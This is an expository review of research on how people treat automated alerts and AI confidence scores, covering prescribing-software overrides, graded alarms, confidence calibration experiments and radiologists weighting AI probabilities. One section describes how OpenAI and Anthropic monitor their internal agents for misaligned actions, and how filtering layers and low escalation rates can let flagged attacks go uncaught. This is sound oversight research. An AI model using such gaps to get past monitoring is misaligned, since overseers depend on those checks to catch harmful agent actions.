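The longest record of how professionals treat such alerts comes from prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Many of these systems use fixed rules instead of AI, but the doctor faces the same decision as someone reviewing alerts from an AI monitor.

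Doctors override most of the alerts they get from computerized order entry systems. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted about 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications at two Saudi hospitals. For inpatients, the software raised more than three alerts for each medication ordered. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and in 37.7% of cases the records contained no reason.

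Many alerts deserve to be discounted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged only 28 of them clinically relevant. That is 7.3%, close to the 8% in the invented example. The researchers chose types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher.

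To find out whether doctors override the right alerts, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians check a sample of overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from the type of alert. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011 and shows that the override rate alone is not very informative.

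| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available (formulary) | 85.0% | 57% |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. The override rates alone would not reveal this difference.

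Another study of kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and that only 85 of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in the patient's kidney function, which a doctor could recognise. Forty prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among prescribers who saw 20 or fewer alerts. This is consistent with frequent alerts making people dismissive, but these prescribers may also have treated different patients.

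The results for drug interaction alerts vary far more. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often, 68.2% were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to serious risks, including heart damage, sharp drops in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction.

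These studies counted an override as "appropriate" if it met the assessors' criteria, which doesn't show that the patient came to no harm. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient, which protects the patient only if the monitoring happens. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at adverse drug effects, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them.

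To reduce the alert load, Poly and colleagues suggest first revising the alerts that doctors rightly override, such as those for allergies and duplicate drugs. That seems reasonable, but a hospital should check its own records before doing so. In the Saudi study, allergy alerts were among those whose overrides assessors most often judged inappropriate, the reverse of Nanji and colleagues' result. Some hospitals instead use alerts that block an order, which changes doctors' choices but does not make the alerts more accurate.

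### Alerts from AI in hospitals and security teams

Newer hospital software uses machine learning to predict which patients will become seriously ill, often with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, reviewed 25 studies of clinicians who used AI tools at work, five of them about sepsis. Across the 25 studies, many clinicians worried that they didn't understand the output or the reasoning behind it. Some thought the tools improved their decisions, some said the tools only confirmed what they already believed, and others found them useless.

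A clinician who can't see why the software flagged a patient is in a similar position to the participants in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, who could not check their alarms. She can examine the patient, but she doesn't know what to look for. The review can't show how often this leads clinicians to dismiss correct sepsis alerts, because it collected experiences, excluded studies that reported only accuracy or effectiveness, and set alert fatigue aside as a problem common to all decision-support software. The drug-alert studies are therefore better evidence on whether clinicians dismiss the right alerts.

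The same arithmetic applies to security analysts who review possible intrusions, because attacks make up a tiny share of the activity their software monitors. A high dismissal rate among these analysts could resemble the doctors' handling of allergy alerts or of kidney alerts. Someone would have to investigate a sample of the dismissed alerts properly to tell which.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how likely a problem is, for instance with red for "probable" and amber for "possible", whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off.

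Suppose the monitor in the earlier example sorted its 109 alerts into 20 red ones, of which 7 were true, and 89 amber ones, of which 2 were true. The PPV would be 35% for red and about 2% for amber. A reviewer with time for only 20 investigations could take the red alerts and find 7 harmful actions. If she picked 20 of the 109 at random, she would find fewer than 2 on average. The grades help here only because the monitor's scores discriminate well between harmful and harmless actions.

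In experiments, people have gained much less from graded judgments than they could have. In the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an automated aid. They performed about equally well whether the aid gave a yes-or-no judgment or a graded one. Three further experiments showed the aid's judgment as a raw signal level, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, a verbal description, or words combined with a position on the screen. The aid improved performance, but people used it very inefficiently in every format.

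In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an accurate aid gave people a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. The researchers compared people's results with mathematical models of how well someone could combine the aid's information with their own. People performed close to the least efficient models and worse than pairs of humans working together. The researchers attributed this to disuse, meaning people gave the aid too little weight.

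These experiments suggest that adding a grade to each alert will not by itself produce much better decisions. They are weaker evidence about queues, because participants had to judge a signal themselves and combine their impression with the aid's, whereas a reviewer with hundreds of alerts can use the grades just to decide what to open first. A system can also do this sorting for her, so the benefit no longer depends on how well she interprets a colour or a percentage. The risk is that she never reaches the amber alerts, which in the example include two of the nine detected harmful actions.

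### Alerts about AI agents

AI companies now monitor the agents their own staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole sequence of actions, can pause the session and prompts the user to review it. If the user decides it was a false alarm, the agent can continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection.

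That adjustment makes sense given the experiments on false alarms. OpenAI also replayed a small set of earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. But the replay doesn't show how users respond to the alerts, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often users resumed a paused session or how often they were right to do so.

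Other monitoring happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI do this. A monitor flags suspicious records of what agents did, and human reviewers then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about this kind of monitoring.

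A company can improve the alerts reviewers see by putting further automated checks between the monitor and the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, including a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it. Suppose a second check in the earlier example kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 95% of the false ones. Reviewers would receive about 13 alerts instead of 109, and 62% of them would be true. But the share of harmful actions that reached a person would fall from 90% to 81%.

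GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent doing something harmful, but not how many of them reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI notes that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring.

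GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and how many of those reviewers escalate. It also wants them to report how long attacks take to detect, and to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The escalation rate would be the most direct evidence of whether reviewers discount these alerts. A low rate could also greatly reduce the share of attacks a company catches. If its monitor flagged 90% of attacks, 81% reached a reviewer, and reviewers escalated half of those, the company would catch about 40%.

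## How reviewers read a confidence score

Reviewers have to interpret the confidence score shown with each case. People disagree about what a score of 90% measures, although it looks self-explanatory. Even those who take it as a probability often read it as higher or lower than the number on the screen.

### What people think the number measures

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence given as a label, a percentage or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source.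 One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during their interview.

Each interpretation of the score leads to a different kind of review. Suppose a ten-sentence reply has a score of 90%. Someone who reads this as the chance that the reply is right expects nine in ten such replies to contain no errors. Someone who reads it as the share of the reply that is right expects about one wrong sentence in every reply and may look for it. Someone who reads it as agreement with the source still has to judge whether the source is reliable. Someone who thinks it means the system has already checked the reply has no reason to check it again.

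Eight interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Most checked chatbot replies at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources, and less by using the AI's stated confidence. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly changed how participants saw a reply, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the reply was right.

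### From the stated number to the perceived one

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) used a dot task like the one in their earlier experiment, but with equal numbers of dots in each colour. Looking carefully at the animation therefore didn't help, and the AI's confidence score was the only useful information. The 200 participants saw the AI's answer, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the answer was right.

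Their model of how people read the score uses log-odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a probability of 60% has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model assumes a straight-line relationship, which is why psychologists call it "linear in log-odds":

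perceived log-odds = b + w × stated log-odds

The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers a person's reading of every score. Sensitivity, w, is how much that reading changes when the score changes. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores the score, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

Li and Steyvers estimated that people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69 on average. A stated 60% has log-odds of 0.405, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.405 = 0.88, which converts back to about 71%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

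| Confidence the AI states | Chance of being right that the average newcomer perceives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 89% |

The average newcomer reads a confidence score of 90% almost exactly as stated but reads low scores as much too high. A score of 30% should be a strong warning, but they read it as about 50%. If reviewers read scores this way at work, they will underestimate the warnings most when the AI's confidence is lowest.

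People varied widely around the average. The standard deviation of w was 1.8, and a normal distribution with that spread would put about a third of people below zero at the start. Li and Steyvers also inferred these values from right-or-wrong judgments rather than asking people what 60% meant to them. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to how any particular reviewer reads a score.

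### How feedback changes the reading

After each judgment, participants saw whether they had been right. The model uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard account of learning from surprise, to update b and w. It first computes a prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the chance of being right that the person perceived. Then:

new b = b + learning rate × error

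new w = w + learning rate × error × stated log-odds

The learning rates for b and w are separate, and each differs depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

For example, a participant with the average starting values might see an overconfident AI state 60% confidence and be wrong. She had read that 60% as a 71% chance that the AI was right, so the error is −0.71. In this group, the learning rate for b after a wrong answer was 0.46, which lowers b from 0.60 to 0.27. The rate for w was only 0.05, so w falls from 0.69 to 0.68. The next time she sees 60%, she reads it as 63%.

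The rule for the sensitivity w multiplies the error by the stated log-odds, which are zero at 50% confidence. An answer at 50% therefore has no effect on w, while answers at extreme scores can have a large one. A wrong answer at 10% confidence raises w, because a low score followed by a wrong answer is evidence that the score is informative.

Each participant saw one of four confidence patterns for 50 trials. The AI was right half the time under every pattern, so always accepting its answer was no better than guessing.

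| Pattern | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence about as well as they learned the standard pattern. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. Their baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and their sensitivity rose to nearly 3. As a result, they ended up treating a stated confidence of 60% as roughly a one-in-three chance that the AI was right.

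The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The non-learners' average sensitivity ended at 0.01, which suggests that many had stopped using the score without realizing they should read it in reverse. The learners reached an average of −2.15.

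These results probably overstate people's ability to correct a bad score in practice, because the signal was almost perfect. The distributions that Li and Steyvers report imply an AUC above 0.99 for the three patterns that were not reversed, so participants mostly had to find the right cut-off. A real model's scores for right and wrong answers overlap much more, so each outcome is weaker evidence about where that cut-off should be.

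Participants also got feedback within seconds on every trial. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if feedback were late or missing, as it often is for working reviewers. A radiologist who clears a woman after a screening may not find out for years whether she missed a cancer. If she calls back only women with high scores, she may learn a lot about high scores but almost nothing about low ones.

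Jones and colleagues found the same need for feedback in two further experiments. People had four conversations with the chatbot and were then tested on a question they were unsure about. With feedback, the chatbot persuaded them 95% of the time if it had been right in all four conversations and 61% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Participants who got no feedback still said afterwards that the chatbot with the bad record had been wrong more often, rating it 4.0 on a seven-point scale against 3.0 for the other, but they hadn't acted on this difference. Jones and colleagues varied the chatbot's record and showed no confidence scores, so their results are more relevant to baseline trust than to sensitivity.

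### When the label points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's confidence doesn't match its correctness. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle on their own, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

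The researchers called the AI "calibrated" on a puzzle if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. Calibration usually describes many answers taken together, so "matched" and "mismatched" are clearer names. Eight puzzles were matched, seven were mismatched and five had medium confidence. After participants saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

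Participants followed the label in both cases. They often rejected right advice when it came with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with an index that compares how often people who started out wrong kept their answer with how often they switched to the AI's right one. An index above 1 means that keeping the wrong answer was more common. It was 0.54 on matched puzzles and 6.29 on mismatched ones. A similar index for automation bias covers people who started out right and then saw wrong advice. It was 0.14 on matched puzzles and 0.46 on mismatched ones, so people gave up a right answer more often when the AI was wrong with high confidence than they did on matched puzzles, though most still kept it.

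The experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels, because everyone saw them. Trials with a no-score group address that question. All participants also got the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the gap between 20 and 2 points could come from the puzzles themselves. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so participants probably had few right answers that wrong advice could change. Confident wrong advice could reduce accuracy more for an expert who is usually right.

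A high confidence score doesn't always make people agree with the AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to rate whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Participants saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector along with its confidence. The higher the AI's displayed confidence, the further people's ratings were from its rating, especially when it had classified the account as a lie.

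Part of this may come from how the researchers measured disagreement. Someone who ignored the AI and always chose the middle of the scale would be far from its confident ratings and close to its hesitant ones. But that doesn't explain why people moved further from accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Reviewers who must accuse someone to agree with an AI, such as fraud investigators, may therefore respond to high confidence differently from people solving puzzles.

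### Whether people notice that scores are off

An older experiment asked people directly whether an AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the city in a photograph with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, the AI's average confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (matching its accuracy) or 80% (overconfident). Most people thought the scores were about right. Only 28.6% of those with the underconfident AI and 26.2% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch, slightly fewer than the third expected from guessing among the three answers.

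Participants adopted 57% of the AI's advice when its confidence matched its accuracy, 70% when it was overconfident and 40% when it was underconfident. Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the well-calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident AI. The advice was equally accurate in all three groups, so the misleading scores reduced the benefit by around 40%.

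A ten-point gap between an AI's stated confidence and its accuracy is hard to detect, even for a reviewer who keeps a careful tally. If an AI states 80% and is right 70% of the time, the share of right answers in a sample of 20 will typically vary by about 10 points by chance. With about 80 checked answers, that variation falls to 5 points and the gap begins to become noticeable. A reviewer who sees many different scores would need about 80 answers near each score.

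In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results with it did not improve significantly.

The warning seems to have reduced people's trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores. Li and colleagues' participants became more likely to reject good advice from a miscalibrated AI, though its answers were as accurate as before. Someone who learns that an AI's scores are ten points too high ought to subtract ten points from the scores rather than trust the answers less.

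This looks inconsistent with *Learning to Trust*, where people corrected for overconfidence well, but the tasks differed. Li and Steyvers asked people only to judge the AI, while Li and colleagues' participants had their own answer to fall back on. People may find it easier to learn what a score means than to keep using a source they know exaggerates, but no experiment here tested both in the same people.

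### Confidence in words

Many AI systems express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Some designers prefer such words because people find them more natural than percentages, but they are also vaguer. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles decades of studies in which people attached numbers to them. "Likely" averages 70% to 72%, but in one of the studies the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret a few phrases, such as "very likely" and "unlikely", similarly enough for them to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work.

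A single reader may not have an exact number in mind either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed people AI answers containing different expressions of confidence and asked for the lowest and highest probability each could mean. The average range ran from 22 points in Italian to 29 in Hindi, with English, French, German, Japanese and Chinese in between.

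Those ranges were also higher or lower depending on the reader's language. Japanese readers gave lower numbers to expressions of high certainty than readers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi readers gave higher numbers to the least certain expressions. Each language had only seven to ten readers. Terranova and colleagues had also dropped readers whose interpretations of very certain or very uncertain phrases seemed implausible, so the full spread could be wider.

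A model's wording can also fail to convey the confidence reflected in its internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question and a language model's answer with its usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Their internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the explanations. These people also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

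The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident in answers that began with a surer phrase, and in answers with longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the barest replies gave only the answer and the phrase. Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest replies.

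Those AUCs are low partly because the models used each phrase regardless of how sure they were. When Steyvers and colleagues looked separately at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate in these cases. The participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they had good reason to doubt.

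The wording of a hedge may matter too. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could look things up. One group saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

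| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically significant change from the answers without hedges. This doesn't show that they work better than impersonal ones, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell more with impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person hedges (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

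The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They still helped, because the AI was right only half the time and any reason to look elsewhere was useful. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even so, that group did no better than people who had no AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, most of the answers that the random hedges led people to doubt would have been correct.

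First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave them out. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested whether refusing some questions, a stronger signal of doubt than hedging, makes an AI's other answers seem more confident. Participants did not see its definite answers as any more confident than those of an AI that never refused. A developer who wants reviewers to know that an answer is reliable will probably have to tell them so, rather than expect them to infer it from the absence of a hedge.

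## How reviewers weigh a score against their own judgment

A reviewer who reads a score correctly still has to combine it with her own opinion. If she thinks the chance of disease is 30% and the software shows 80%, her final answer depends on how much weight she gives each number. In a large experiment with radiologists, researchers measured those weights and found that even a good AI can fail to improve professionals' judgments.

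### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they used a slider to show how likely it was to be present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it did not use the clinical history. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

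Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI distinguished patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the participants did, with an AUC of 0.85. But when the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard instead, the AI beat fewer than half of them.

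Seeing the AI's probabilities shrank the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18.3%. But their answers did not get significantly closer to the expert opinion, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Clinical history brought their answers 4.0% closer to the expert opinion on average.

The flat average combined gains and losses. Radiologists who saw the AI's probability did better than those who didn't when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but worse when its probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, while those who had been confident that the finding was absent did worse with it. The AI gave few X-rays a very high probability, so the experiment is much less informative about those.

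A reviewer who correctly combined the AI's probability with her own judgment would do no worse on average for seeing it, because she could always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the two wrongly. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### Too little weight on the AI

Agarwal and colleagues describe the combination with a formula in log-odds, the scale on which 50% is zero:

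final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds

The radiologist's own log-odds come from the probability they gave without the AI. The evidence from the AI is the amount by which its score ought to shift that opinion. If the AI and the radiologist rely on independent evidence, this amount is the AI's log-odds minus the log-odds of the base rate. Both opinions already include the base rate, so adding them without this subtraction would count it twice. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

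Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 30%, and the AI's score, based on independent evidence, is 80%. The log-odds are −1.39 for the base rate and 1.39 for the AI's score, so the AI's evidence adds about 2.77 to the log-odds.

| | Correct updating | Estimated radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the AI, after weighting | 2.77 | 0.72 |
| Own log-odds, after weighting | −0.85 | −0.75 |
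| Final log-odds | 1.92 | −0.03 |
| Final probability | 87% | 49% |

Only 20% of patients have the condition, so the AI's 80% is very strong evidence for it, and the radiologist's own 30% is also above the base rate. The correct probability is therefore higher than both. The radiologist is estimated to raise their probability, but by far too little.

Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", meaning that b is smaller than d. They use "automation bias" for the opposite, giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own view, whether or not the AI is wrong. The estimate of b varied with the model used. It was 0.53 in a version that allowed for evidence shared by the AI and the radiologist, and it was well below d in every version. Radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI.

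Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but it can't by itself explain why the AI made some answers worse. The participants' recommendations implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the chance of disease is above one in three. In the example, the radiologist would not have recommended follow-up at 30%, but with the AI she reaches 49% and does. If she had updated correctly, she would have reached 87% and made the same recommendation. Someone who updates in the right direction but not far enough will miss some changes she should have made, but the full evidence supports any change she does make.

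This guarantee holds only if she gives her own opinion full weight (d = 1). With d = 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 32% and sees an AI score that adds no information ends up at 34%, just over the threshold. Only opinions already near the threshold can cross it this way. Giving the AI too much weight can also do harm, by pushing people past the correct answer, but on average these radiologists gave it too little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to a different mistake.

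### Counting the same evidence twice

When a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray, both may respond to the same faint shadow. If they do, the AI's score adds less information than an independent test would. If the AI responds only to what the radiologist has already seen, its score should not change her mind at all.

To use the AI's score correctly, a radiologist would have to compare it with the score she would expect given how the X-ray looks to her. The estimates suggest that radiologists instead compare it with the base rate, as if the score were based on separate evidence.

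In another invented case, the base rate is again 20%, the radiologist's own estimate is 60%, and the AI's score is 40%. Taken alone, the AI's score is evidence for the condition because it is twice the base rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves from 60% to 65%. But suppose the AI usually gives about 70% to X-rays that she rates at 60%. A score of 40% is then unusually low and should make her less confident. If 45% of past patients with this pair of scores had the condition, she should have lowered her estimate to 45% instead of raising it. Giving the AI's score less weight makes her error smaller, but her estimate still moves up.

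The experiment shows the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not. The researchers estimate that correct updating would have lowered their probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the radiologists' unassisted readings by how the AI's evidence taken alone compared with what it added to the radiologist's own evidence. The last column of the table shows how seeing the AI's output changed the average distance from the expert answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers are improvements. The average distance in the whole experiment was 0.22.

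| The AI's evidence, taken alone | Share of readings | Change in distance from the expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed the right way and was no stronger than what it added | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Pointed the right way but looked stronger than what it added | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Pointed the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row are large, but the losses in the other two rows are more common. When each row is weighted by its share of cases, the gains and losses almost cancel, which fits the lack of average improvement.

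This evidence for double counting is indirect, because it comes from comparing models of what the radiologists might have been thinking. The best model predicts the direction of the effect in each row but understates its size. In the first row, it predicts an improvement of 0.018, while the actual improvement was 0.095. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. This fitted less well, since radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

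Even if an AI's score of 40% is perfectly calibrated, a radiologist can't tell from the score alone how much of the evidence behind it she has already used. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues would give most X-rays either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist.

### How sure reviewers are of themselves

In the formula, a reviewer's confidence in her own answer determines how strong an AI score it takes to change her mind. With a base rate of 20% and independent evidence, an AI score of 69% should move a reviewer from 10% to 50%. With the estimated weights, it would take a score of 99.8%, though that figure is an extrapolation because the researchers capped probabilities at 95% when fitting the model. This resistance does little harm if confident reviewers are usually right.

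Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from the same 227 radiologists to compare how confident each radiologist was, on average, without the AI and how often that radiologist was right. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate on their own, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. That is about as large as the average gain across 15 findings, where accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

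This is an association, and it is not very robust. It was not statistically significant when Martin measured the gap using expected calibration error, or when he looked only at the largest of the experiment's three groups. Better self-knowledge might help people use AI, but nobody in this study tried to improve it.

Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that people's confidence in themselves may influence reliance more than their confidence in the AI. In the paper's first experiment, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's plan. Those who asked tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI.

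In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and participants who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not notice the missing step. A reviewer may therefore feel surer after seeing an AI's answer without having checked it.

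Clinicians diagnosing skin cancer were only slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when an AI was unsure, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first seeing only the AI's diagnosis, then also seeing its explanation and how certain it was. When they saw only the diagnosis, their confidence averaged 7.54 when the AI was sure and 7.47 when it was unsure. When they also saw the explanation and certainty, the averages were 7.82 and 7.69, so the gap grew only from 0.07 to 0.13.

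The AI's stated certainty made almost no difference to the clinicians' trust in its diagnosis, which averaged 6.95 when it expressed certainty and 6.96 when it did not. Trust depended far more on agreement, averaging 7.55 when the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they differed. Some loss of trust is reasonable after a disagreement, since one of the two must be wrong. But a clinician who judges the AI mainly by whether it agrees with her gets little help catching her own mistakes. These are trust ratings, so they don't show whether the clinicians changed their decisions.

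In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people gave their own judgment more weight than their ability justified. On a 100-point scale, their ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's when the AI called an account a lie, but only about 5 points further from "truthful" than the AI's when it called an account truthful.

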